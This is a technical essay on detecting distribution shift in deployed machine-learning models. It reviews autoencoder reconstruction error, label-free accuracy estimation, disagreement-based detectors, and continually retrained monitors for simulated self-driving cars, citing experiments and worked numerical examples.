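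The prediction must also not depend on the values it is supposed to predict. A language model meets this condition because it predicts each token from the earlier ones, and its losses add up to −ln p for the whole text. Masked prediction also meets it, because the network fills in the hidden patches from the visible ones. The formula then gives a proper density for the hidden patches, though not for the whole image. A plain autoencoder fails the condition because it receives the entire image before rebuilding it. Its error measures how much of the image is lost in compression, which may be very little even for an improbable image. A variational autoencoder deals with this by adding a penalty for the information held in the code, which makes its loss an upper bound on −ln p(x).

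For a plain autoencoder, the gap is only an empirical score, not a lower bound on a divergence. Engineers can still compare it with the gaps from control replicas.

### Autoencoders that copy unfamiliar inputs

A network that copies every input exactly has zero error on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Retraining cannot lower that error, so the loss gap is also zero and the network cannot detect a shift in inputs. A narrow code is supposed to prevent the network from copying every input exactly.

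The copy's error can stay low even when inputs shift far from the training data. Bouman and Heskes (2025) show this for autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild their inputs, in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*. In their simplest example, every training point has two equal coordinates, such as (1, 1) or (2, 2). An autoencoder needs to store only one number to rebuild such points, and it may then rebuild (1000, 1000) just as well, although that point is far from the training data. They prove that larger linear autoencoders have the same weakness, because they perfectly rebuild any point that lies along the directions the code preserves. Many modern networks use a component called the ReLU, which can make them behave like linear ones beyond the edge of their training data.

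Bouman and Heskes also trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, with a code of only two numbers. They searched the possible codes and constructed an image that resembled none of these digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. An alarm based on reconstruction error would have rated the artificial image as more normal than every training image.

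Bouman and Heskes had to search for this image, and the problem did not appear with every choice of digits or every random starting point. Their experiment proves that such failures exist, but it does not measure how often deployment inputs would trigger them. They advise users to run a similar search before trusting an autoencoder. Retraining a replica does not remove the problem. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the loss gap can never exceed the frozen reference's own error, and an unfamiliar input that the reference rebuilds almost perfectly will add almost nothing to the gap.

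Current detectors, including DataEval's, still often rely on the raw error. The autoencoder in *Improving Real-Time Concept Drift Detection using a Hybrid Transformer-Autoencoder Framework* (2025) does too. It learns from the first batches of a data stream and is meant to catch broken relationships between features, as when prices are shuffled among records. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring methods in medicine, warns that such detectors are sensitive to noise and to the quality of their training, and may miss shifts that the reconstruction task does not capture. It also describes a detector for mammograms that combines the reconstruction error with changes in the autoencoder's codes.

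### Autoencoder features and the classifier's own outputs

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019) made the most extensive comparison of codes like these with other signals. They simulated shifts in the MNIST handwritten digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs by adding noise, rotating, moving and enlarging images, removing images of one class, and making adversarial changes. Most shifts came in several strengths and affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. They gave the detectors between 10 and 10,000 test images.

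Each detector reduced the images to a short list of numbers, then tested whether the numbers for the new images differed from those for the old ones. Two used the 32-number code of an autoencoder, one trained and one with its random starting weights. Another used the probabilities that an ordinary classifier assigned to the ten classes. Rabanser and colleagues did not test reconstruction error. The table gives the share of simulated shifts that each detector found at a 5% significance level. The researchers ran the maximum mean discrepancy test on at most 1,000 images because it takes a lot of computation.

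| Numbers compared | Test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained autoencoder's code | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 18% | 38% | 55% | 69% |
| Untrained autoencoder's code | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Classifier's probabilities | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Trained autoencoder's code | Maximum mean discrepancy | 18% | 38% | 59% | – |
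| Untrained autoencoder's code | Maximum mean discrepancy | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Classifier's probabilities | Maximum mean discrepancy | 16% | 35% | 50% | – |

The classifier's probabilities gave the best results overall when used with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The autoencoders did better with maximum mean discrepancy, but still found fewer shifts than the best classifier-based detector at 100 and 1,000 images. Training the autoencoder did not consistently help. With 10,000 images, the trained code found fewer shifts than the untrained one and slightly fewer than a test on the raw pixels, which found 72%. On this evidence, learning to reconstruct images does not produce features that are especially good for finding shifts.

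Even the best detector missed many small changes. With 10,000 images, it detected the weakest noise in only 10% of cases and the removal of images from one class in 70%. The deployed classifier already produces its probabilities without extra computation, so a copy would be worth training only if it detected shifts better than those probabilities do. Rabanser and colleagues did not test reconstruction error or retrain any model on deployment inputs, so their study does not show whether a loss gap would be better.

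Their detectors also found a shift between the official training and test images of MNIST, which researchers usually treat as the same distribution. The 6s in the training images lean slightly further to the right than those in the test images. Engineers choosing data for a control replica could easily overlook such a difference, and detecting it would not tell them whether it is harmful.

In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) reproduced part of *Failing Loudly*. Their detection rates differed from the published ones by three to five percentage points on average, but they did not repeat the tests on autoencoders or classifier outputs. They also added artificial drift to a table of 137.5 million records from an online retailer. A version of maximum mean discrepancy detected strong drift 80.4% of the time, with false alarms 3.2% of the time. When the drift changed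 fewer than 0.6% of the records, neither this test nor the other leading one could reliably detect it.

*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested two monitoring toolkits on a change from one set of aerial images to another. Detection generally improved when each window contained more inputs, although one statistical test did well even with the smallest windows. Larger windows therefore usually make alarms more reliable, but they also delay them because the operator has to wait for more inputs.

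### The weights as a signal of drift

Retraining also changes the copy's weights, and these changes may contain information that the loss gap doesn't. For example, fog and snow could produce equal gaps but move the weights in different directions.

Guan (2026), in *Latent States in Neural Networks*, tested whether weights record periods of drift. He divided Reddit posts into 35 windows of 60 days and Yelp reviews into 56 windows of 90 days. For each window he trained ten classifiers to sort the posts by type of misinformation or predict the reviews' star ratings. Two networks can do the same calculation with their internal units in a different order, so he first matched the order of the units across networks. He then compressed each set of weights to three numbers and fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a sequence passes through a series of unobserved states. The model divided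 the Reddit posts into 11 periods and the Yelp reviews into 15.

If these periods reflect real changes in the data, a classifier should do better on other windows from its own period than on windows from different periods. Guan measured this with the macro F1 score, which averages a per-class measure of accuracy and runs from 0 to 1. Classifiers scored 0.109 higher within their own period on Reddit and 0.018 higher on Yelp. Much of this advantage came from closeness in time, since it fell to 0.027 and 0.006 when he compared only windows equally far apart.

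Guan did almost as well by cutting each timeline into the same number of equal blocks without using the weights. The unadjusted advantages were 0.104 and 0.017, so the weights improved the position of the boundaries only slightly. The periods also followed changes in how common each class was, especially on Reddit, where an operator with labels could have measured those changes directly. Some of the advantage remained after he controlled for class frequencies and time, though very little on Yelp.

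Guan's classifiers learned from labels, whereas a replica learns to predict inputs, so his results may not carry over. He also fitted the hidden Markov model to each complete timeline, which finds past periods but does not provide a live alarm. Replicas would be easier to compare if they all start from θ₀ and train only briefly, because their units should mostly stay in the same order. Their weights would still differ from window to window because the training images differ by chance, so engineers would need control replicas here too, to measure how much the weights move when the inputs have not shifted.

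## Why a shift in inputs does not show whether accuracy has fallen

A replica's loss and weights can show that the inputs have changed, but an operator usually wants to know whether the deployed model now makes more mistakes. A shift is harmful if it raises the model's error rate by more than the operator will tolerate. Without further assumptions, no score calculated from the inputs alone can separate harmful shifts from harmless ones.

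### The argument

The argument has three premises.

1. The replica, the frozen reference and the control replicas receive no labels from deployment. Anything an operator calculates from them depends only on data from before release, the deployment inputs, and chance events in training such as the order of the batches.
2. Two deployments can have the same distribution of inputs, P(x), but different correct answers, P(y | x).
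3. The deployed model's weights are fixed, so it gives the same answers to the same inputs in both deployments. If those answers are correct less often in one of them, the model is less accurate there.

Any score calculated from the inputs therefore has the same distribution in both deployments, and the same chance of passing its threshold. Suppose the model is accurate in one deployment and inaccurate in the other. A monitor that raises a false alarm on 5% of days in the accurate deployment will detect the problem on only 5% of days in the inaccurate one, however many inputs are collected.

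The second premise can fail if the model's answers affect later inputs. A road camera's mistakes don't change the traffic, but people who get a bad reply from a language model may rephrase their question, so the model's mistakes can leave traces in the text that users write.

Suppose the camera takes 10,000 images a day and the classifier labels 9,500 of them correctly, an accuracy of 95%. Of those 9,500, 4,500 show electric scooters, which count as bicycles until the road authority reclassifies them overnight as motorcycles. The next day's traffic looks the same, but the classifier still labels the scooters as bicycles, so its accuracy falls to 50%. The frozen reference's average error is 0.010 on both days, and the adjusted gap still averages zero.

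Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, give an even simpler case. A classifier learns to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, and after its release the definitions of the two digits swap. A classifier that was 95% accurate would then be 5% accurate, and unlabelled images could not reveal the drop.

Inputs can also shift a lot without accuracy falling. Suppose the council resurfaces the road in pale concrete. Most pixels in every picture change, and the frozen reference's error rises from 0.010 to 0.030, while the retrained replica's error is 0.011. The gap is 0.019, nearly four times the gap on the foggy day. The classifier may still be right 95% of the time if it relies on the outlines of vehicles, which have not changed.

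| Inputs | Accuracy | Example | Adjusted gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Holds | Ordinary day | Near zero | No alarm, correctly |
| Unchanged | Falls | New rule for scooters | Near zero | Missed failure |
| Shifted | Holds | New road surface | Large | Needless alarm |
| Shifted | Falls | Fog | Usually large | Useful alarm |

The gap cannot distinguish an ordinary day from one under the new scooter rule, or a new road surface from fog. Its size does not show whether accuracy has fallen either, because the monitor may still predict inputs well after a change that makes the deployed model less accurate. A few true labels would help, since they show directly whether the model's answers are right.

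### What extra assumptions can add

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a more exact version of this limit. Even someone who knows the labelled training distribution and the new input distribution perfectly can work out an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only if their assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible P(y | x). Every method that estimates accuracy without labels therefore relies on some assumption about the shift, and no method works for all shifts.

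The blurred motorcycles and bicycles show why the assumption matters. Suppose 80% of the vehicles in the training data are motorcycles and 20% are bicycles, and 10% of the images of each are blurred. The classifier gets every clear image right and calls every blur a motorcycle, so it is wrong on 2% of images. Later, the camera records 36% clear motorcycles, 54% clear bicycles and 10% blurs. Two explanations fit these figures exactly:

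- Under label shift, bicycles now make up 60% of the vehicles and 60% of the blurs. The classifier is wrong on 6% of images.
- Under covariate shift, a blur is still a motorcycle with probability 80%. The classifier is wrong on 2% of images, as before.

An operator who knows that only covariate shift has occurred can estimate the new error rate by reweighting old labelled examples:

error = average of w(x) · 1[f(x) ≠ y], where w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

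Here f(x) is the deployed model's answer, and 1[f(x) ≠ y] is 1 when that answer is wrong and 0 otherwise. The weight w(x) is the probability of x in deployment, q(x), divided by its probability in training, p(x). The method requires that every kind of deployment input also occurred in training.

A replica that assigns probabilities could in principle supply these weights, because ln w(x) is approximately ℓ(x; θ₀) − ℓ(x; θ′), the loss difference whose average is the gap. However, this difference can vary by hundreds or thousands of nats from one image to another, so one labelled example could outweigh all the others.

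Garg and colleagues propose a simpler method based on the deployed model's confidence. On old labelled data, they choose a confidence threshold such that the share of predictions below it equals the error rate. They then estimate the new error rate as the share of new predictions below the same threshold. If 5% of predictions fell below it before release and 20% do in fog, the estimated error rate is 20%. In their tests on image and text data, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They also prove that the method must fail on some shifts. It fails on the scooter rule, for example, because that shift doesn't change the classifier's confidence.

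### Three independent views

Steinhardt and Liang instead assume that each input splits into three parts, called views, that are independent given the correct label. Someone who already knows that a picture shows a lorry would then learn nothing more about the other two parts from seeing one of them. They also assume that the model's loss is a sum of separate contributions from the views, plus a term that doesn't depend on the label. They do not assume that the deployment data resemble the training data, or that P(y | x) stays the same.

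A simplified version with two classes shows how this can work. It follows an idea that Steinhardt and Liang trace to Dawid and Skene (1979). Suppose a separate classifier looks at each view, and classifier i is right with probability a_i whichever class is correct. Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agree_ij = a_i a_j + (1 − a_i)(1 − a_j)

Write b_i for 2a_i − 1 and c_ij for 2 agree_ij − 1. The equation then becomes c_ij = b_i b_j, and three classifiers give enough equations to solve for each accuracy:

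b_1² = c_12 c_13 / c_23

Agreement rates can be measured without labels. Suppose classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of inputs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of c are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so b_1² is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, and b_1 is either 0.8 or −0.8. Classifier 1 is therefore right either 90% or 10% of the time. The agreement rates can't show which, because swapping the labels leaves them unchanged. Steinhardt and Liang choose the matching of classes that gives the lowest loss, which is correct only if the model's predictions still roughly follow the true labels.

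Their full method also handles more classes, as well as losses based on predicted probabilities. To test it, they built each image from three random pictures of the same digit, taking a third of the pixels from each, which guaranteed that the assumption held. They then dimmed each pixel according to its distance from the centre. The method estimated the model's loss accurately from 10,000 unlabelled images at various strengths of dimming.

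Real pictures rarely meet this condition, and Steinhardt and Liang call it the most restrictive part of their framework. Fog covers a whole road scene, so if one part of a picture is hazy, the others probably are too, whatever vehicle it shows. The method also can't detect the scooter rule, because it would give the same estimate from the images before and after the change. That estimate would be wrong on at least one of the two days.

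### Using one task to predict accuracy on another

Another approach is to measure how the model's accuracy has varied in the past with accuracy on a task that needs no human labels. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021) used rotation prediction in *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*. Software turns each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and a network has to identify the angle. Rotation prediction is a different task from input prediction, but both get their correct answers from the data.

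In one study, a single network was trained to classify images and to predict how they had been rotated, with both tasks sharing all but the last layer. The researchers then made hundreds of altered test sets by changing backgrounds, adding noise or blur, and adjusting colours. Across these sets, the correlation between classification accuracy and rotation accuracy was 0.977 for CIFAR-10 and 0.883 for COCO photographs. A straight line fitted to these results converts rotation accuracy into an estimate of classification accuracy.

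On real datasets the estimates were less reliable. For three collections of photographs, they were off by two to three percentage points. For the USPS set of handwritten digits, the estimate was 53.1% and the true accuracy was 65.5%. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected to match CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy was 88.2%, down from about 94.8% on CIFAR-10. The estimate was 91.9%, so the estimated fall was less than half the true one.

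Deng and colleagues suggest that classification accuracy and rotation-prediction accuracy move together because both tasks use the same features, so a shift that degrades those features lowers both. The same link might hold for a replica with a copied encoder, at least until retraining changes its features. A companion autoencoder shares no features with the deployed model, so this explanation gives no reason to expect its error to track accuracy. Rotation prediction also fails for objects with no clear right way up, such as balls.

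In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues found that the relationship between how far inputs have shifted and how much accuracy has fallen often does not hold when the type of shift changes. They used classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and calculated several distances between ordinary images and artificially distorted ones. They fitted a line relating each distance to the loss of accuracy, then used it to predict accuracy on natural shifts, such as new photographs, video frames and sketches.

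Assuming no loss of accuracy gave an average error of 23 percentage points on the natural shifts. Using the model's average confidence as the estimate reduced this to 9.2 points. None of the common distances did better than average confidence, and the closest, maximum mean discrepancy, had an error of about 10 points. Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spreads of two sets of features, had an error of only 3.9 points on new artificial distortions but did worse than average confidence on natural shifts, so an operator who tested it only on artificial distortions would have trusted it too much.

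Rotation prediction also did worse than the classifier's average confidence on both artificial and natural shifts. The two studies' results may differ partly because Guillory and colleagues kept the classifier's features fixed and trained only the part that predicts rotations, whereas Deng and colleagues trained the features on both tasks.

The best method Guillory and colleagues tested subtracted the model's average confidence on new images from its average confidence on ordinary ones. With a fitted line, its average error was 5.0 points on natural shifts, but it was off by 38.9 points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. They did not test a loss gap, but their results suggest that a curve fitted on artificially distorted images would be a poor way to estimate accuracy on natural shifts from a gap.

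### Disagreement among models that fit the training data

If several models fit the training data equally well but give different answers to new inputs, the training data do not settle which answers are right. This is the idea behind the test by Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, which they call Detectron. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, developed it into a method called D3M that needs neither the training data nor any retraining after release. It has three steps:

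1. **Train.** Engineers train the deployed model with a last layer that gives a range of plausible scores for each class instead of a single score. The model's answer is the class with the highest average probability.
2. **Calibrate.** They take a batch of m held-out inputs from before release and draw K alternative sets of answers from the model's range of scores. For each set they count how often the answers differ from the model's usual ones, and they keep the highest rate. Repeating this on many batches shows how much disagreement to expect without a shift.
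3. **Deploy.** They do the same with m new inputs and raise an alarm if the highest disagreement rate is above a chosen percentile of the earlier ones.

With ŷ for an alternative answer and ȳ for the usual one, the score for a batch is:

φ = max over k of (1/m) Σ_i 1[ŷ_i^(k) ≠ ȳ_i]

With the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile, about 5% of batches trigger a false alarm when nothing has shifted. Sampling only the last layer produces mostly similar answers, so Nguyen and colleagues add variety by picking each answer at random according to its probability. A less confident model then gives conflicting answers more often, so the score is closely related to average confidence, and the alarm could miss a model that is confidently wrong.

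The mathematical guarantees cover an idealised two-class version of the method, which searches every model that fits the training data well enough. If none of these models disagrees with the deployed model more often on the new inputs than on the old ones, the false-alarm rate stays close to the chosen level. If the highest disagreement rate is larger on the new inputs, the method detects this with high probability, given enough data. When the deployed model is poorly trained, other models may already disagree with it so often on the old inputs that a harmful shift doesn't raise the highest rate. The method then detects the shift hardly more often than it raises false alarms.

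These guarantees concern disagreement, and connecting it to accuracy requires assuming that the correct answer to each input stays the same. Under that assumption, if the deployed model's error rises, a model that always gives the correct answer must disagree with it more often. Nguyen and colleagues state that the converse, that greater disagreement implies greater error, holds if the disagreement rate rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the deployed model's original error rate and κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. The inputs on which two models disagree form one such set, so their share cannot rise by more than κ. The condition therefore can never hold when the inputs have shifted, and the theory does not show that an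 alarm means lower accuracy.

The experiments give more direct evidence. The table shows how often three methods detected shifts known to reduce accuracy, with the false-alarm rate set at 10%. The last column gives the results of a test on the classifier's own outputs, similar to the detector that did best in *Failing Loudly*.

| Shift | Inputs per batch | D3M | Detectron | Test on classifier outputs |
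|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at different hospitals | 10 | 38% | 24% | 13% |
| | 50 | 69% | 82% | 46% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 40% | 37% | 7% |
| | 50 | 74% | 83% | 12% |
| Tissue slides from different hospitals | 10 | 89% | 97% | 16% |
| | 50 | 99% | 96% | 87% |

D3M came close to Detectron in most of these tests, although Detectron needs the training data and has to fine-tune models during monitoring. D3M's results varied widely between training runs. For heart patients in batches of 50, the average was 69%, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

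Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether D3M avoids raising alarms over harmless shifts, using hospital records to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. A model trained on patients from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in later years. They report on their project page that detectors based on distances between distributions raised many alarms over this period, while D3M raised few. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients over 85. Accuracy fell, and D3M detected the shift more often as that share grew. This is evidence that disagreement can separate some harmful shifts from harmless ones, but it comes from one natural shift and one that the researchers created.

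### Alerts from a deepfake-speech monitor

*Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues, 2026) examines what alerts mean for systems that classify recordings as genuine speech or deepfakes. Its monitor takes the 1,024 numbers that a detector calculates internally for each recording and measures how far they lie from the averages for genuine and fake training recordings. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to differences in directions where the training recordings vary little. The monitor does not reconstruct the recordings.

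A recording counts as close to a group if its distance is within the range that covers 95% of that group's training recordings. If it is close to only one group, the system accepts the detector's decision. If it is close to both or neither, the monitor raises an alert and sends the recording for review.

The table gives results for two detectors, AASIST and MHFA, trained on the ASVspoof 2019 benchmark. The error is the equal error rate, measured at the threshold where a detector accepts fake recordings as often as it rejects genuine ones.

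| Test recordings | AASIST: error | AASIST: alerts | MHFA: error | MHFA: alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.13% | 17.9% | 1.37% | 21.0% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 10.86% | 23.2% | 17.47% | 20.3% |
| In-the-Wild | 6.96% | 75.5% | 7.31% | 58.3% |

MHFA's error rate was almost thirteen times as high on ASVspoof 5 as on ASVspoof 2019, but the alert rate was slightly lower. In-the-Wild caused nearly three times as many alerts as ASVspoof 5, although MHFA's error rate on it was less than half as high.

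Prokeš and colleagues tested two further detectors, trained on ASVspoof 5, on new recordings from the same benchmark. The monitor flagged 78.0% of the recordings for the first detector and 81.1% for the second. They found that this was partly because genuine recordings also differed from the training data, presumably as a result of different audio compression and recording conditions. At the decision threshold they used, the first detector accepted 32.3% of the deepfakes and the second accepted 17.3%, and each wrongly rejected a smaller share of the genuine recordings. More than half of the first detector's alerts, and more than three-quarters of the second's, must therefore have been for recordings that the detector had classified correctly.

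The alerts still prevented many serious errors. For the AASIST detector trained on ASVspoof 5, the share of deepfakes accepted without an alert fell from 32.3% to 0.02% on the same benchmark. Flagging 78% of recordings at random would have cut it to about 7%. On ASVspoof 2019, the share fell from 59.4% to 0.15%, but the monitor flagged 99.7% of all recordings, and flagging that many at random would have worked almost as well. Prokeš and colleagues ran these tests on stored benchmark recordings, so they did not measure whether human reviewers could cope with so many alerts.

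## When the monitor itself keeps learning

An operator who gets too many needless alarms can retrain the monitor, without labels, on the inputs that caused them. However, the deployed model may mishandle some of those inputs, and the retrained monitor may no longer raise an alarm for them. Researchers in Lugano, Switzerland, have tested such retraining on simulated self-driving cars.

### SelfOracle

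*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) describes SelfOracle, a monitor for cars in the Udacity driving simulator. The deployed models were three networks trained to steer from camera images by copying a human driver. SelfOracle is a separate autoencoder trained to reconstruct images of normal driving in sunny weather.

For each new image, SelfOracle calculates the mean squared reconstruction error and averages it over the last few frames, so that one odd image doesn't trigger an alarm. To set the threshold, the team fitted a gamma distribution to the errors on normal images. This curve suits quantities that are always positive and occasionally large. With F for the fitted cumulative distribution and ε for the permitted false-alarm rate, the threshold is:

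θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

In one example, the curve has shape 15 and rate 392, so the average error is 15/392 ≈ 0.038. A threshold of about 0.065 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The team ran 72 simulations, one for each combination of three driving networks, three tracks and eight conditions. One condition was sunshine, and the others were rain, snow, fog, a day-night cycle, and mixtures of these. The simulator recorded a failure whenever the car hit something or left the road. An alarm counted as a correct warning only if it came in a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before a failure.

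With a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, the variational autoencoder correctly warned of 77% of failures. It raised false alarms in 4.6% of safe windows in sunshine and 11.9% in the altered conditions. Only 28% of its alarms in the altered conditions came before a failure, partly because the weather was often too mild to make the car fail. Stocco and colleagues report warnings up to six seconds before a failure, but caution that the weather in their runs worsened gradually, which may have made early warnings easier.

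They also tried a network that predicts each frame from the previous ones. It ranked dangerous windows above safe ones about as well as the variational autoencoder, with an AUROC of 0.915 against 0.924. But it warned of only 10% of failures, so the fitted threshold was far too high for it.

### Choosing images for retraining

In the 2020 workshop paper *Towards Anomaly Detectors that Learn Continuously*, Stocco and Tonella tried to reduce the false alarms by retraining the variational autoencoder on images from the car's own runs. Retraining on every image that had raised an alarm would have taught it to accept dangerous scenes too, so they used only those that had raised an alarm while the car seemed to be driving well.

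They tested two ways of judging this. One was the driving network's uncertainty, which they measured by Monte Carlo dropout. The network predicts the steering angle for the same image many times, each time with a different random selection of its units switched off. If the predictions vary little, the network counts as confident. The other was the car's distance from the centre of the road. The two versions of the rule were:

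- keep the image if its reconstruction error is above 0.0472 and the variance of the steering predictions is below 0.00328
- keep the image if its reconstruction error is above 0.0472 and the car is less than 1.5 metres from the centre

Neither version needs a human label. The distance does more than describe the input, because it depends on how the deployed model steered.

Stocco and Tonella ran the car on one track in sunshine and then in light rain, which the monitor had not seen in training. They limited the speed to 15 mph, half the speed in the training data, because the repeated predictions took so much computation that the car drove worse at higher speeds. In sunshine, the uncertainty rule picked out 64 of the 65 false alarms and the distance rule picked out 30. The researchers then retrained the autoencoder with extra copies of the selected images and ran the car again.

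| Weather | False alarms before | False alarms after | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunshine | 65 | 1 | 5.12% | 0.09% |
| Light rain | 143 | 13 | 13.48% | 1.05% |

The new runs used the same track, so the autoencoder had already learned from very similar pictures. The results don't show how it would do on another road. There is even less evidence about how often the monitor misses failures. The car had no failures in sunshine and only two in rain, and the monitor detected both of them, before retraining and after. A monitor that catches only half of all failures would still catch two out of two a quarter of the time.

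### Three tracks and weighted retraining

In *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Tonella extended the work to three tracks (Lake, Jungle and Mountain), with a separate driving network and autoencoder for each. They attribute the false alarms in sunshine mainly to imbalance in the training images. The autoencoder reconstructs common scenes well and rare ones badly, even when the car can handle both.

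The workshop paper's method deals with this by changing how often each image appears in the training set. In one example, a run contains 2,314 images that the autoencoder rebuilds well and 26 likely false alarms. Keeping half of the first group and two copies of each image in the second gives 1,209 images. But when false alarms are common, the extra copies make the training set grow quickly.

The newer method gives each image a weight instead:

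weighted loss = Σ w_i · error_i

Each image's weight w_i comes from its reconstruction error, so retraining concentrates on poorly reconstructed images without extra copies of them. If the weight is proportional to the error, an image with twice the error of another contributes four times as much to the loss when retraining starts.

The table shows results for weighted retraining with the uncertainty rule and a code of 16 numbers. False alarms are counted on sunny runs, and the detection rates are for rain, three seconds before a failure.

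| Track | False alarms before | False alarms after | Failures detected before | Failures detected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 142 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Jungle | 190 | 30 | 59% | 84% |
| Mountain | 116 | 2 | 61% | 90% |
| Average | 149 | 11 | 73% | 91% |

Smaller codes were less reliable. In one set-up with a code of two numbers, the older copying method reduced failure detection on the Mountain track from 61% to 42%. In another with four numbers, weighted retraining reduced detection on the Jungle track from 59% to 56%. Retraining can therefore increase missed failures even when it greatly reduces false alarms.

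Stocco and Tonella also measured *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network gets worse at old data as it learns new data. They calculated the average change in error on images that the autoencoder had rebuilt well. For an autoencoder with a 16-number code, trained on squared error, the change was 39 with weighted retraining and 44 with copying, while the alarm thresholds ranged from 253 to 326. Their measure ignores the direction of the change, so it also counts improvements as forgetting.

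The uncertainty rule picked out 92% of the false alarms, but this is weak evidence that it can distinguish safe scenes from dangerous ones. The uncertainty threshold was set so that about 95% of ordinary images would fall below it, so most images in almost any selection from a sunny run would have counted as confident.

The detection results also do not cover the main danger. The retraining images came from sunny runs and the failures from rainy ones, so the monitor never learned from the weather in which the car failed. The workshop paper retrained the monitor on rain, but that test included only the two failures.

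### When the driving model is confident but wrong

Both retraining papers warn about the link between the driving model and its monitor. If the model drives acceptably through a scene that should count as an anomaly, the selection rule adds that scene to the monitor's training data, and the monitor becomes less sensitive to similar scenes. Stocco and Tonella did not see this in their experiments, but they say the consequences could be far-reaching and need more study.

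In one of their illustrations, a driving network takes a right-hand bend at 30 mph in sunshine but leaves the track at the same bend in rain. Steering is easy on a straight stretch before the bend, so the car would probably stay in its lane even in rain, and the network would be confident. The rule would then keep the rainy images. After retraining, the monitor could reconstruct rainy images well enough to raise no alarm as the car entered the bend. Speed creates a similar problem because the monitor receives only images. If it learns to accept rain from a car travelling at 15 mph, it may also accept the same rain at 30 mph.

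The rule cannot correct this mistake because it classifies images as safe based on the driving model's own confidence. A model that trains on its own answers has the same problem.

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) trains its monitor on simulated collisions instead of the driving model's confidence. The monitor reads the messages that pass between a car's perception, prediction, planning and control software, and estimates the risk of a collision within the next few seconds. After each round of training, a search program looks for simulated situations in which the monitor makes mistakes. The monitor then trains on those situations, with the recorded collisions as labels.

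They compared this search with random sampling and with a search for crashes alone, using dangerous situations that the monitor had missed. Their method scored up to 13.2 points higher on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that is high only when a monitor finds most dangers and raises few false alarms. The method needs a simulator to supply the collisions, so an operator could not use it with unlabelled road images alone. Its labels are also less useful when the simulation is less realistic.

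### Slow drift

A monitor that trains on every input it receives can also learn to accept unfamiliar ones. If the inputs change slowly, it can adapt at every step and never show a large error.

Suppose each input is a single number with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean starts at 0 and rises by 0.01 at every step. The monitor has its own estimate of the mean and corrects 10% of the estimate's error at each step. This is the same as gradient descent on half the squared error with a learning rate of 0.1. The lag, which is the distance between the true mean and the estimate, follows this equation:

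lag_(t+1) = 0.9 × lag_t + 0.01

The lag stops growing when the correction equals the movement, so 0.1 × lag = 0.01 and the lag is 0.1. For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is half the squared distance between their means. The monitor's divergence therefore settles at 0.1²/2 = 0.005 nats. The frozen reference's estimate stays at 0, so its divergence keeps growing.

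| Step | Mean of the inputs | Updating monitor's lag | Updating monitor's divergence | Frozen reference's divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.065 | 0.002 nats | 0.005 nats |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.099 | 0.005 nats | 0.125 nats |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.100 | 0.005 nats | 0.500 nats |
| 300 | 3.0 | 0.100 | 0.005 nats | 4.500 nats |

By step 300, half of the inputs lie above a value that only about one training input in 740 exceeded. The deployed model's weights have not changed, so it may now be making many mistakes. The updating monitor's average loss has risen from 1.419 nats before the drift began to 1.424. For a rise this small to exceed three standard errors, each average would need about 180,000 inputs. With only 1,000 inputs per step, the frozen reference's average loss would pass a threshold of three standard errors after about 37 steps.

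The updating monitor's error depends on how fast the inputs drift, not on how far they have already moved. An operator who also ran the frozen reference would see the total movement in the loss gap, which would be about 4.5 nats at step 300. Someone who can influence the inputs could exploit this weakness by changing them gradually.

### Adapting quickly without forgetting

The operator could have the monitor correct less of its error at each step. This would make slow drift easier to see, but the monitor would take longer to adapt to a sudden, harmless change, such as a new road surface.

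| Error corrected per step | Final lag under the slow drift | Final divergence | Steps to halve the error after a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.5 nats | 69 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.005 nats | 7 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.0002 nats | 1 |

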